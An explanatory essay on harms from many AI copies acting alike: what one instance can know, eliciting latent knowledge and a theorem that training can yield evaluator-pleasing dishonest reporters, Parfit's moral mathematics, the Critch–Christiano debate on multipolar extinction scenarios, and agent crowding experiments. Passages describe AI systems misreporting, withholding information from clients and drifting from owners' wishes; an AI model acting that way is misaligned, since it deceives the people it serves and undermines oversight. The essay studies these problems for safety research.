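# Harms from many AI copies acting at once that no single copy knows about

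## What one copy of a model sees, and what overseers hope to learn by asking it

Companies that offer an AI model run many copies of it at once. The copies answer different people, trade for different investors and screen applicants for different employers. Their separate actions can add up to an aggregate effect, an outcome that no single copy brings about and that can be large even when the effect of each action is tiny. A thousand copies may push down a company's share price by each selling a few shares, turn away the same applicant at one employer after another, or send requests to one server until it stops responding. Similar models from different developers can also produce aggregate effects. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

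These harms come from correlated action. Copies choose alike more often than independent deciders would because they share weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds), training data, instructions or inputs. Large numbers alone do not explain the harms, since thousands of people also sell shares on any given day and their choices partly cancel out. No copy needs to intend the harm, and often none has any sign of it.

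Overseers, meaning the developers, businesses and public bodies responsible for a model, can look for such harms by asking the model what it knows or by measuring what many copies do. Much AI safety research aims to make a model's answers reliable, so that it would report what it knows even when its overseers cannot check the answer. How much that would help with these harms depends on what a single copy knows.

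### One session and its limits

An instance is one running session of a model, with its own context and no access to what other sessions see or do. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) separates the model, which is an architecture with a set of weights, from two kinds of instance. A physical instance is a chip running the model. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware computes each step. "Instance" here means the virtual kind, because hardware is a poor guide to where one session ends and another begins. A single chip can process several conversations in parallel without giving any of them access to the others' text, and successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California.

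Each time the model predicts a token (a word or part of a word), components called attention heads fetch information from earlier positions in the same conversation, but not from anyone else's conversation. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that even in Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links (8 heads in each of 80 layers, reaching back to 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

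*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes what a coding assistant's model receives. At every call, the user's software sends it a system prompt (standing instructions on how the model should behave), a list of the tools it may use, and the whole history of messages and tool results. The servers that run the model keep no state between calls, so whatever an instance knows about the present moment is in that text or follows from the text and the weights together. Tools can give an instance more information. For example, an instance with a market-data tool can look up a share price, but the price reflects the orders of other instances along with everyone else's, and the instance can't separate them from the price alone.

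An instance can know in a general way that it is one of many. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, states that Claude "is talking with a large number of people at once". It concludes that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", and recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the response that is best across all of them. This advice is sensible and partly addresses the problem, but the exercise yields only a guess about who might plausibly send such a message. The instance still doesn't know how many people sent it this morning, or what happened after they all got the same reply. Anthropic concedes that Claude typically cannot verify what people tell it about themselves, and that it could in principle contribute unknowingly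 to an outcome as bad as a global pandemic.

How much the copies have in common depends on what was copied. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, discusses whether seventeen Claude instances are one agent or seventeen, and notes that a person who duplicates an agent may copy the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. Each extra thing the copies share gives them another reason to make the same choices, but doesn't let them see what the others are doing. Two copies that branch off from one conversation share its history up to the split, but neither knows what the other does afterwards.

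### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Overseers hope to learn what a model knows by asking it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the standard formulation of this hope in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They posed the problem of getting a model to report truthfully what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. The problem is now named after the report, usually shortened to ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model's internal computation uses, whether or not the model reports it.

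One example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanisms that guards a diamond. The AI system that operates it relies on a predictor, a trained model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would judge good. Some of the sequences it finds are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

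Christiano and colleagues propose using the predictor's internal computation to check on the diamond. They do not want to depend on more cameras, which would help for a while, because a clever enough plan might defeat them all and because it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to defend against one's own security system. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, its computation must reflect the tampering somewhere, or the forecast would have been wrong. One could therefore attach a second output, the reporter, which uses the same computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

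People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, so they would train it on easy scenes and hope that it carries over to hard ones. Two very different reporters would pass that training. A direct translator puts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage. On easy scenes, the two give the same answers and get the same training scores. They differ when the footage would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. Human mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and scores better for it. Christiano and colleagues found it unclear whether training would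 produce the translator or the simulator, even if the answers were flawless.

To study aggregate effects, it helps to assume that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) has been solved. From here on, an "honest" instance is one that answers every question with what it knows. If a harm still goes unreported, the cause is something other than dishonesty.

### What is proved, and what people are trying

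Nobody has solved ELK. In June 2026 Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave the problem a mathematical form and proved a limit on one family of solutions. They describe the world as a diagram of variables joined by causal arrows, with extra nodes for the agent's answer and for its reward. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if y is the most probable value by the agent's own lights, that is, if

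Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

for every alternative ŷ, where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. An answer is truthful if y is the actual value. The two can come apart. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy, and who repeats their call on the one occasion when they are wrong, is honest and mistaken.

The paper's counterpart to the human simulator is the evaluation simulator, an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. One theorem assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, and that the agent's answer changes nothing in the world except its reward. Every agent that earns the best possible reward in training is then a dishonest evaluation simulator. Another theorem assumes that evaluations are perfect throughout training, but that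 the evaluator would err in some situation outside it. A training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a reward for being right with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. Both rewards favour the same behaviour in every training situation, so no amount of feedback on behaviour can distinguish them.

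The result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. The theorem about perfect evaluations shows that such training may go wrong, but not how likely that is. It applies only to training that is "indifferent", which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. The theorem would not cover a method that someone had good reason to think favours direct translators. It also might not cover one that rewards a model for what researchers find in its internal workings, an approach the paper lists as future work. The proofs also assume that people and the model describe the world with the same variables, which excludes cases where a model's concepts have no human equivalent. The result rules out a guarantee of honesty from this kind of feedback on behaviour alone. That is a real setback for anyone who hoped to certify a model by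 questioning it, but honest models may still turn out to be common.

Friedl and colleagues call an agent "in a position to correctly guess" a fact if its observations single out the true value, and they show that a capable enough agent in that position is truthful whenever it is honest. Without such observations, honesty doesn't guarantee truthfulness. An instance asked how many other instances are selling the same share today can honestly give its best guess, but the guess carries almost no information about the actual number because the instance cannot see what the others are doing.

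Practical work, meanwhile, focuses on single models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) traces research from simple probes, which recover correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output is wrong, to trained decoders that interpret that activity. To give such methods a known target, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use specific knowledge while denying that they had it. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was incorrect or evasive. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under many stated levels of oversight quality, in the hope that it will behave as an ideal evaluator would want once deployed.

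The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to a more basic question. *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 ARC took up the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random samples. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who is back as director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer writes that a tool for telling whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", the part of the programme closest to the SmartVault, is "mostly on the back burner". He also grants that no analysis of a network can reveal how often people ask it for homework help and how often for relationship advice. Someone has to count those requests, just as someone would have to count how many people asked it to sell today.

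### Where the missing fact can be

Sometimes one instance has enough information to work out the combined effect of many. Suppose a fund uses one instance to direct 400 others, and each of the 400 sells 50 shares in the same company. The directing instance wrote the orders and receives the results in its context, so it can calculate that 20,000 shares are on sale. If it tells the fund's managers that only small routine sales are under way, it is being dishonest, and a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would fix this failure.

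Suppose instead that there is no directing instance. Four hundred investors each have their own instance, and each instance sells on one day in ten. If the instances decide independently, about 40 will sell on a typical day, and the number will seldom pass 60 (the standard deviation is 6). This is the independence baseline, the outcome to expect if each decision were made separately at the same average rates. If they all react to the same signal in the same way, all 400 sell on one day in ten and none sell on the other nine. Each instance's own history looks the same in both cases. The difference appears only in pooled records, which combine the logs or decisions of many instances, so it is nobody's latent knowledge until someone pools them. If the investors use several brokers, there may be nobody who does so.

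Complete logs from all 400 instances would not be enough to determine how far the price falls. That depends on how many buyers are waiting, at what prices, and on how other traders react to the first drop. Someone would have to measure the fall in the market itself, and doing that properly means estimating what the price would have been without the sales, which no one observed.

One incident can have parts in all of these places, so each case raises the same four questions. The first is what the harm was and who bore it, since copies can agree without doing damage, as when a thousand of them give the same correct answer to a sum. The second is whether the actions added up because of shared weights, a shared instruction, a shared input, or simultaneous demand for something scarce. The third is what an honest instance could have said when it acted, given only its own context. It might have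 been able to explain the whole problem, give a conditional warning ("if many others have this instruction, the price will fall"), or say nothing useful. The fourth is who could see the overall pattern. That might be the developer, a broker, an exchange or a regulator, but in some cases nobody could see it until researchers put the records together.

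## Why an honest answer can leave out the joint effect

When 400 investors' instances sell at the same moment, one might reasonably suspect that the instances knew about the simultaneous selling somewhere in their internal computation, and that better questioning would have revealed it. Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) can help examine this suspicion, because an appendix lists informal signs that a model knows a fact it has failed to report.

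### When a model counts as knowing something

The appendix requires that a model never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they describe a situation in which almost anyone would say the model knew its answer was worse. Someone asks about a fact, Z, and the model answers A although A′ is right. The question is plainly about something in the world, and A and A′ are far apart compared with any uncertainty about Z. People roughly understand how Z affects what they can observe. The model understands how people use the words, and it answers correctly when people can work out Z for themselves.

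The other signs concern training, which adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it does at its task. Z must affect which outputs have a low loss. Some feature of the model's computation must track Z, and this tracking must help explain why the loss is low. In the case at hand, the same feature must also give the model's output a lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have if A were right.

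The tampered camera in the SmartVault example shows all these signs, since the predictor needs to track the tampering to score well.

Now let Z be the number of shares that all copies of a trading model sell this morning. The first group of signs is present, because the question is clear, "a few hundred" and "several million" are very different answers, and people understand what heavy selling does to a price. The signs about training are often missing. Suppose the developer trained the model on recordings of past markets. The model chose when to buy and sell, the recording showed what the price did next, and the developer scored the model on the client's profit. No copies of the model traded in those markets, so the number of copies selling never made any output better or worse.

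The condition about tracking is half met. The copies share weights and read the same news, so a feature that inclines one copy to sell is probably active in many others. The feature therefore correlates with total sales. But it lowered the training loss because it predicted falling prices, not because it correlated with the number of copies selling. A perfect tool for reading the feature would find something like "this share looks overpriced", with no count of sellers.

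This could change if the developer trained thousands of copies together in one simulated market, or used recent data in which copies had already moved prices. Crowding would then affect the scores, so tracking signs of it could improve them. The model might learn to recognise an unusual burst of selling, for example. Such signs could still fall far short of showing how many copies were acting.

An instance that shows none of these signs may still know about the joint effect, however. Christiano and colleagues say their criteria are not necessary for knowledge. They don't know how to test the criteria in an arbitrary situation, and they leave the final verdict to human judgment. They also allow that a model might meet every criterion and still not really know. An instance with 50,000 orders listed in its context can add them up even if no such total ever mattered in training. The criteria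 show only that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to represent the joint effect. Concluding that a particular instance is ignorant of it also requires checking that neither its context nor its tools supply the missing number. They usually don't supply it when the instances serve separate clients.

The worry behind ELK is that AI systems will make important decisions while "understanding all sorts of basic and critical facts" about the consequences and not telling anyone. The total that the copies sold this morning is also a basic and critical fact, but each copy acted without knowing it.

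### Fifty thousand small sales

Suppose that selling one client's holding lowers a share's price by 0.0001% on average, and that 50,000 copies each sell one such holding within a few minutes. If the effects add, the price falls by

50,000 × 0.0001% = 5%.

If each sale instead takes 0.0001% off the price left by the previous one, the total fall is 4.88%, almost the same. Real markets may depart further from simple addition because the fall also depends on the waiting buyers.

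Any of the 50,000 instances can truthfully say that its sale barely matters, because without it the price would have fallen by 4.9999% instead of 5%. An automatic check of each order's own effect would also miss the joint effect. If the check blocks every order that would move the price by more than 0.1%, all 50,000 orders pass, because each is a thousand times too small to trigger it. Together they move the price by fifty times the limit. The check may still be good at catching single large orders, which is its job.

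Asking more copies doesn't help. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when copies of one model check each other's work, a failure they all share can look exactly like genuine agreement, because every agent is confident and none flags a problem. The trading case is harder still because all 50,000 reports of a negligible effect are correct. To guard against dishonest reporters, Christiano and colleagues suggest training a varied set of them and treating a plan as suspect if even one reports tampering. This is good advice when the model's computation contains the truth and some reporters fail to pass it on, but even a varied set of reporters can't recover a number that the computation doesn't contain.

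Whether an honest answer includes the joint effect depends on how the question is worded. The answer to "How much will your sale move the price?" is the marginal effect, the difference that one action makes with everything else held fixed. To answer "What will the price do in the next ten minutes?" honestly, the instance has to include whatever it expects other sellers to do. It could truthfully answer 0.0001% to the first question even when it should respond to the second with a serious warning to its client. Overseers who ask only about marginal effects will therefore not hear about the joint effect.

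### Parfit's torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the gap between marginal and joint effects in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Its best-known example involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In one version, as the writer Julian Sanchez retells it, each torturer turns a switch that puts a single victim in agony. In the other, each torturer turns a dial that slightly increases the current in every victim's machine, by too little for the victim to notice. The victims end up in the same agony, although no torturer has made any of them noticeably worse off. Parfit holds that the torturers in the second version act no less wrongly than those in the first.

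In the example, an action can look harmless for two separate reasons. One is that its effect is spread thinly over many people. If agony is a thousand steps on a dial, a torturer in the second version adds one step for each of a thousand victims, or a thousand steps in all. A torturer can calculate this total without knowing that any other torturers exist. An instance can also calculate the total effect of its own sale. If the company is worth $10 billion, a fall of 0.0001% takes $10,000 off its market value. Whether a paper loss of that size harms anybody is debatable, but an honest instance could estimate and report it.

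Small chances can hide an effect in a similar way. A $100 share that trades in whole cents cannot fall by 0.0001%, which is a hundredth of a cent. Instead, roughly one sale in a hundred lowers the price by a cent and the others do nothing. "My sale will probably not move the price" is then true, but the average effect is still a hundredth of a cent per sale. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) discusses small chances and small effects separately from the effects of sets of acts. The separation is useful here because a single instance can correct for small chances and small effects with arithmetic, but it can't calculate the effect of a set without knowing what is in the set.

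Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's verdict on the torturers and agrees that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but finds all three of his main arguments highly questionable. One of them relies on the claim that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. That dispute doesn't arise for prices, because an exchange records every cent whether or not anyone feels it.

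An action can also look harmless because many people act. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, defines this mistake as the belief that, if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act are relevant. Parfit's case against this belief rests mainly on overdetermined harms, which would have happened even if any one person had acted differently. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed, neither shooter made a difference to the death. The share sales would have this structure if the exchange suspended trading whenever a price fell by 4%. Forty thousand sales would be enough to cause the suspension, so if 50,000 copies sold, each could truthfully say that trading would have stopped even if it had not sold.

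Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he writes that the mistake was his own and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He still cared about the victims, but he now thought that moral theory can do without separate claims about what a group ought to do, as long as each member takes proper account of what the others will do.

The argument uses a case from the philosopher Donald Regan in which two people who cannot communicate each choose between A and B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose A, neither could have done better alone, because switching to B would have produced a mismatch. A person who asks "What should I do?" treats the other's choice as fixed, but when the two ask "What should we do?", both choices are open, and the answer is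 that both should choose B. If each reported honestly on only their own options, both would correctly say that they had done the best they could.

Parfit sees this as a puzzle for theorists more than a practical problem, since groups make no decisions beyond those of their members. In practice, each person should do what has the best expected results given the evidence, including evidence about the other person. Each can expect the other to aim for the best outcome, so both choose B. If a credible joker has told each of them that the other will choose A, both will choose A, and Parfit blames the joker rather than the theory. This reply seems right to me as an account of blame, but it depends entirely on what each party has reason to believe about the others.

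Parfit's draft also shows how someone can act well without that information. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and another gate does the reverse. A third gate saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know one of the other two would save all ten. A trading instance has a similar option when it doesn't know whether thousands of copies are selling too. It can sell a client's holding in small portions over the day, accepting a slightly worse expected price so that new buyers have time to arrive if the other copies are selling.

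### Reasoning as one of many copies

A capable model also knows more than the example suggests. It can infer that many copies of it are running, that they share its weights, and that many of them have read the same news. If it is inclined to sell, others probably are too. Anthropic's constitution for Claude states that the choices of copies with the same weights are highly correlated, and that consistent mistakes compound. An honest Claude instance that trades shares could warn its client about this without seeing anyone else's orders.

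An instance that knows it is one of many copies can learn a lot about what the others are doing from its own choice alone. Suppose it sells on one day in ten and thinks it equally likely that the copies move in step or that they decide independently. Before reading today's news, it expects 10% of the copies to sell. Then it decides to sell. If the copies move in step, all of them are selling, and if they are independent, about 10% are. Its estimate therefore rises to the average of the two, 55%.

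The instance still hasn't learned whether the copies act together, because it would sell on one day in ten either way. It also doesn't know how many copies there are. With 500 copies, 55% means 275 sales and a fall of less than 0.03%. With 500,000, it means 275,000 sales and a fall of 27.5%, if the effects add. The same honest answer is therefore consistent with anything from an unnoticeable dip to a crash. Even with a reliable count, to estimate the fall the instance would need to know how many copies have clients who own the share, how their instructions differ, and how many buyers are waiting.

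Not knowing how many copies are acting also limits what each copy can do about the problem. Suppose the market can comfortably absorb 500 sales. Copies with identical information can't agree on which 500 should go first, since any reason for one copy to go first applies equally to the others. They can each decide at random instead. If there are 50,000 copies and each sells with a probability of 1%, about 500 will sell, and rarely more than 550. But a copy has to know the total to choose the right probability. If there are 500,000 copies, the same 1% rule produces about 5,000 sales.

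Similar reasoning helps more when the copies need to choose alike. Parfit borrows an observation from the economist Thomas Schelling that two people who must both call "heads" or both call "tails", without communicating, usually succeed because "heads" is the obvious choice. Copies of one model should be very good at this, since whatever seems obvious to one will tend to seem obvious to the rest. That same tendency makes it harder for them to choose differently when they need to.

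Reasoning as one of many copies is most useful before deployment. A developer could ask a single honest instance what might go wrong if 50,000 copies traded for separate clients, and a good answer would mention that they might all sell at once. The developer could then limit total sales or have someone count them. Developers can also train or question a model on the copies' combined activity, but that requires records from many instances.

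### Would an aligned system warn people?

In 2021, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano argued about whether AI systems that do what their owners want would warn people of a collective harm. The argument began with Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes several futures in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause.

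In the main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another ever faster and form a "production web" that needs no outside input. People receive large amounts of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

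Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace by automating themselves, and the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards its outcome whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. Critch concludes that correcting one AI system or company at a time may not stop a dangerous process of this kind. He wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on the preferences of individual systems.

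Christiano, who published the ELK report with his colleagues later that year, replied in the comments on the post. He asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine involved had that goal. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not discuss the situation openly with the board. Even if most other companies' systems were misaligned, he argued, an aligned one would want human help avoiding a catastrophe. Christiano granted that the process might be invisible to the aligned systems as well as to people, but he found it hard to see why it would be without a clearer account of how it worked.

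Critch answered that the AI might give the warning without changing the outcome. In his version, the board has already told the AI executive to check in less often because the meetings slow the company down. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. The board tells it to go ahead anyway, since rival companies are doing the same. All the boards would prefer to slow down together, but they fail to reach a deal.

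Christiano did not accept that such an executive was aligned. He saw it as a standard example of misalignment, because it keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting further from what they really want. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and noted that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is far from 1. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees, but thought this executive fell badly short on any scale. He agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

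Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano and extended the argument to governments. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they were heading for extinction, and that those few leaders would have both the means and the motive to force a slowdown. Another commenter offered a counterexample in which military AI systems that are loyal but poor at judging conflict persuade their governments, in good faith, to adopt threats that end in a catastrophic war. Shulman answered that AI powerful enough to be given such authority should also be good at forecasting the danger, and should report it with well-calibrated probabilities.

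Christiano and Shulman make the stronger argument about warnings in Critch's main story, the production web. The harm builds up over months or years and shows in food and water supplies, so an AI executive with access to company records and the news would have plenty of time to notice. The story is then mainly about people who can't act together on what they know, which is close to how Critch describes it.

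The 50,000 share sales are different. They fit the possibility that Christiano granted but could not explain, a process that is invisible to aligned systems. The harm arrives within minutes, and each instance sees only one client's orders and a public price, so none of them knows how many copies are selling. Shulman's calibrated forecasts would help only in part. An instance might forecast that more than half of the copies will sell at once on one trading day in 200, but checking whether that forecast is well calibrated requires comparing it with what the copies did.

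### Ignorance, coordination and alignment

Critch and his critics disagreed less about the word "alignment" than their argument suggests. Christiano uses it for what a system is trying to do, and by that standard the trading instances are aligned, because each tries to serve its client and tells the truth. Vanessa Kosoy, whose objections to Critch's post were similar to Christiano's, accepted that AI systems aligned to different users could still produce a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone pursues their own interest and all end up worse off. Preventing that might take separate technical research. Critch recommended research on groups of AI systems, social choice, fairness and transparency, but said he would not call any of it alignment research.

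It is therefore largely correct to say that the fall in the share price is a failure of competence or coordination, and no argument against work on alignment or ELK. "Coordination" fits well because the clients, brokers and developer had no arrangement for noticing that everyone was selling at once. "Competence" fits less well. A more capable model would give a better general warning and might sell more gradually, but no model, however intelligent, can work out the number of sellers from inputs that don't contain it.

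Some versions of the case would still be alignment failures. Suppose an instance reads a news report that thousands of copies of its model are selling the same share. It expects the price to fall sharply but tells its client only that the client's own sale will have a negligible effect. The statement is true, but the instance has withheld information the client would want. Better methods for eliciting knowledge could catch that omission, but not the same omission by an instance that never saw the report.

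## Agents competing for servers, budgets and appointments

The 50,000 share sales are hypothetical, but researchers have watched real models crowd onto a scarce resource. In autumn 2026 two groups published experiments in which AI agents, each acting for a different user, needed servers, budgets or appointments, and there weren't enough for everyone. The experimenters controlled what each agent could see and logged every choice, so readers can compare what an honest agent could have reported with what happened to the group.

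### Nine jobs and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of 16 agents one computing job to run on either of two simulated servers. In each of four rounds, every agent with an unfinished job sends it to server A or server B, or waits. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. If a server receives more jobs than it can process, a lottery picks which ones it processes, and the other agents have to try again. Any job still unfinished after the fourth round misses its deadline. Each agent's instructions are to get its own client's job done, and they include no goal for the group.

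Server B can process two jobs per round. Server A is down for the first two rounds, then recovers and can process six. The agents all receive the same status report, but it is two rounds out of date, so in the last two rounds it still lists A's capacity as zero. An agent can find out that A is working only by trying it or by learning that another agent's job succeeded there.

In a test where 12 agents had so far used only B, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in none of 1,152 decisions when the instructions didn't explain that A might recover. With a 69-word explanation and a more detailed status report, Luna chose A 58% of the time and Haiku 99%. Because Haiku's agents nearly all chose A, nobody used B in 11 of its 12 groups, and the groups completed an average of 6.1 of eight possible jobs in that round. Luna's agents were more divided between A and B, and its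 groups averaged 7.5 jobs.

To study what happens once the news is out, Ezaki and colleagues fixed the earlier rounds so that nine agents remained with one round to go, and one job had already succeeded at A. In some runs all nine agents saw a record of that success, which was true and more recent than the status report. If m agents then choose A and b choose B,

completed jobs = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

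A can complete six jobs by the deadline and B can complete two, so nine agents complete eight jobs if they split seven and two or six and three. If all nine choose A, they complete only six, and three jobs miss their deadline while B stands idle. Each client's interest does not conflict with the group's here, because an agent that joins eight others at A has a 6 in 9 chance of success but would be certain to succeed if it alone switched to B.

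But the nine agents have identical prompts, so, like the trading copies, they can split up only by chance. If each independently chooses A with the same probability, they complete the most jobs on average, 7.40, when that probability is about 74%. Even then, the group splits six to three or seven to two only slightly more than half the time.

Most of the models fell far short of that. Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups of nine, or 216 decisions, with each of five models. Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol chose A all 216 times, Luna 215 times, and Claude Opus 5.5 212 times, refusing to answer in the other four cases. Groups of these four models completed six jobs or slightly more. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many jobs, 147, to the smaller server and completed 4.88 per group. The record could still help. Sol's groups completed 6.00 jobs with it but only 2.12 without it, because nearly all the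 copies then chose B.

Telling agents how busy each server had been also had mixed effects. In a version with no breakdown, some groups of Luna's agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 of these groups, sixteen agents chose A, the ten that A turned away all moved to B, and the eight that B turned away all moved back to A. In the second round, ten agents competed for B's two places while A's six went unused. When the experimenters hid the counts, most agents retried A, and the average wait fell from 1.25 rounds to 0.83. In the version with the breakdown, however, agents could tell from the counts that A was working again. When Haiku's agents weren't told that A might recover, they missed 20% of deadlines if they saw the counts and 74% if they didn't.

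An honest agent in the final round could have reported that A was working and warned that B would be idle if everyone went to A, but it could not have said how many agents would go there. Ezaki and colleagues gave Luna and Haiku part of this missing information by telling them that nine agents remained. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna became more likely to choose A under one layout of the status report and less likely under another.

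A developer could have found the problem by running the same prompt many times. Ezaki and colleagues measured how often agents in 11 groups chose each server, then predicted how many jobs a twelfth group would complete by assuming its agents chose independently at those rates. Where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by only 0.056 jobs. The measurement needs repeating because the rates drift. In four batches of runs with the same instructions and no success record, the share of Luna's requests that went to server A ranged from 27% to 52%.

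### A warning that everyone receives

Warning agents about each other may not make them spread out evenly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini, which chose every day between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents using that road, so an even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes.

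The experimenters then added one sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same message and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The average trip time rose to 95 minutes, with about 96% of the agents on one road. Nearly all of them avoided the recommended road, and their explanations mostly mentioned other drivers switching to it or crowding it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would need 26.4. Yet all ten groups stayed stuck for all 100 rounds of the experiment, although each agent could see its own slow trips from the previous five days.

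The added sentence resembles the conditional warning that an honest instance can give about its copies. Such a warning is useful to someone who can direct the traffic, but if every copy receives it, they all react to it in the same way. Warning only some of the agents worked better. In groups of 20, where unwarned agents received plain travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned, and 95 with all 20 warned.

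Groups of 20 human participants averaged about 62 minutes whether they received the same warning or plain travel times. Some people habitually took the recommended road and others habitually avoided it, which may be why the groups stayed balanced between the roads. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If the agents had been travelling for clients, the agents' similarity would have delayed those clients.

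The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it reasoned before answering, averaging 70 to 75 minutes with the warning, but GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. The format of shared information can matter as much as its content. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), by the same three researchers, found that GPT agents synchronized when they read a numerical summary of one another's positions but not when they read a histogram, while Claude agents could do the reverse.

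### Giving each copy a different number

If common inputs lead copies to make the same choice, varying the inputs might make their choices differ. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without any instruction to use it. In one condition, all nine members of a group received the same number, and in the other, each received a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers nine times each, so they differed only in how the prompts were grouped. The table shows the average number of jobs completed in the final round, out of a possible eight, and how many of the 216 decisions were for server A.

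| Model | Jobs, no number | Jobs, same number | Jobs, different numbers | Chose A, same number | Chose A, different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 | 160 | 158 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 | 142 | 144 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 216 | 216 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 | 216 | 212 |

Sol and Gemini agents spread out across the servers when their numbers differed, and each group completed about two more jobs than when its agents shared a number. Someone who checked only how often these agents chose A would have missed the change. When Sol's agents shared a number, 17 of the 24 groups sent every job to A, and the other seven sent nearly every job to B and completed two to four jobs. With different numbers, almost every group used both servers. As with the 400 investors' instances, the problem is visible only when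 the records are pooled.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had found a likely reason for this in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The penalty was the squared difference between the share taking part and a target of one third. Each prompt included a long random identifier. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of its possible range.

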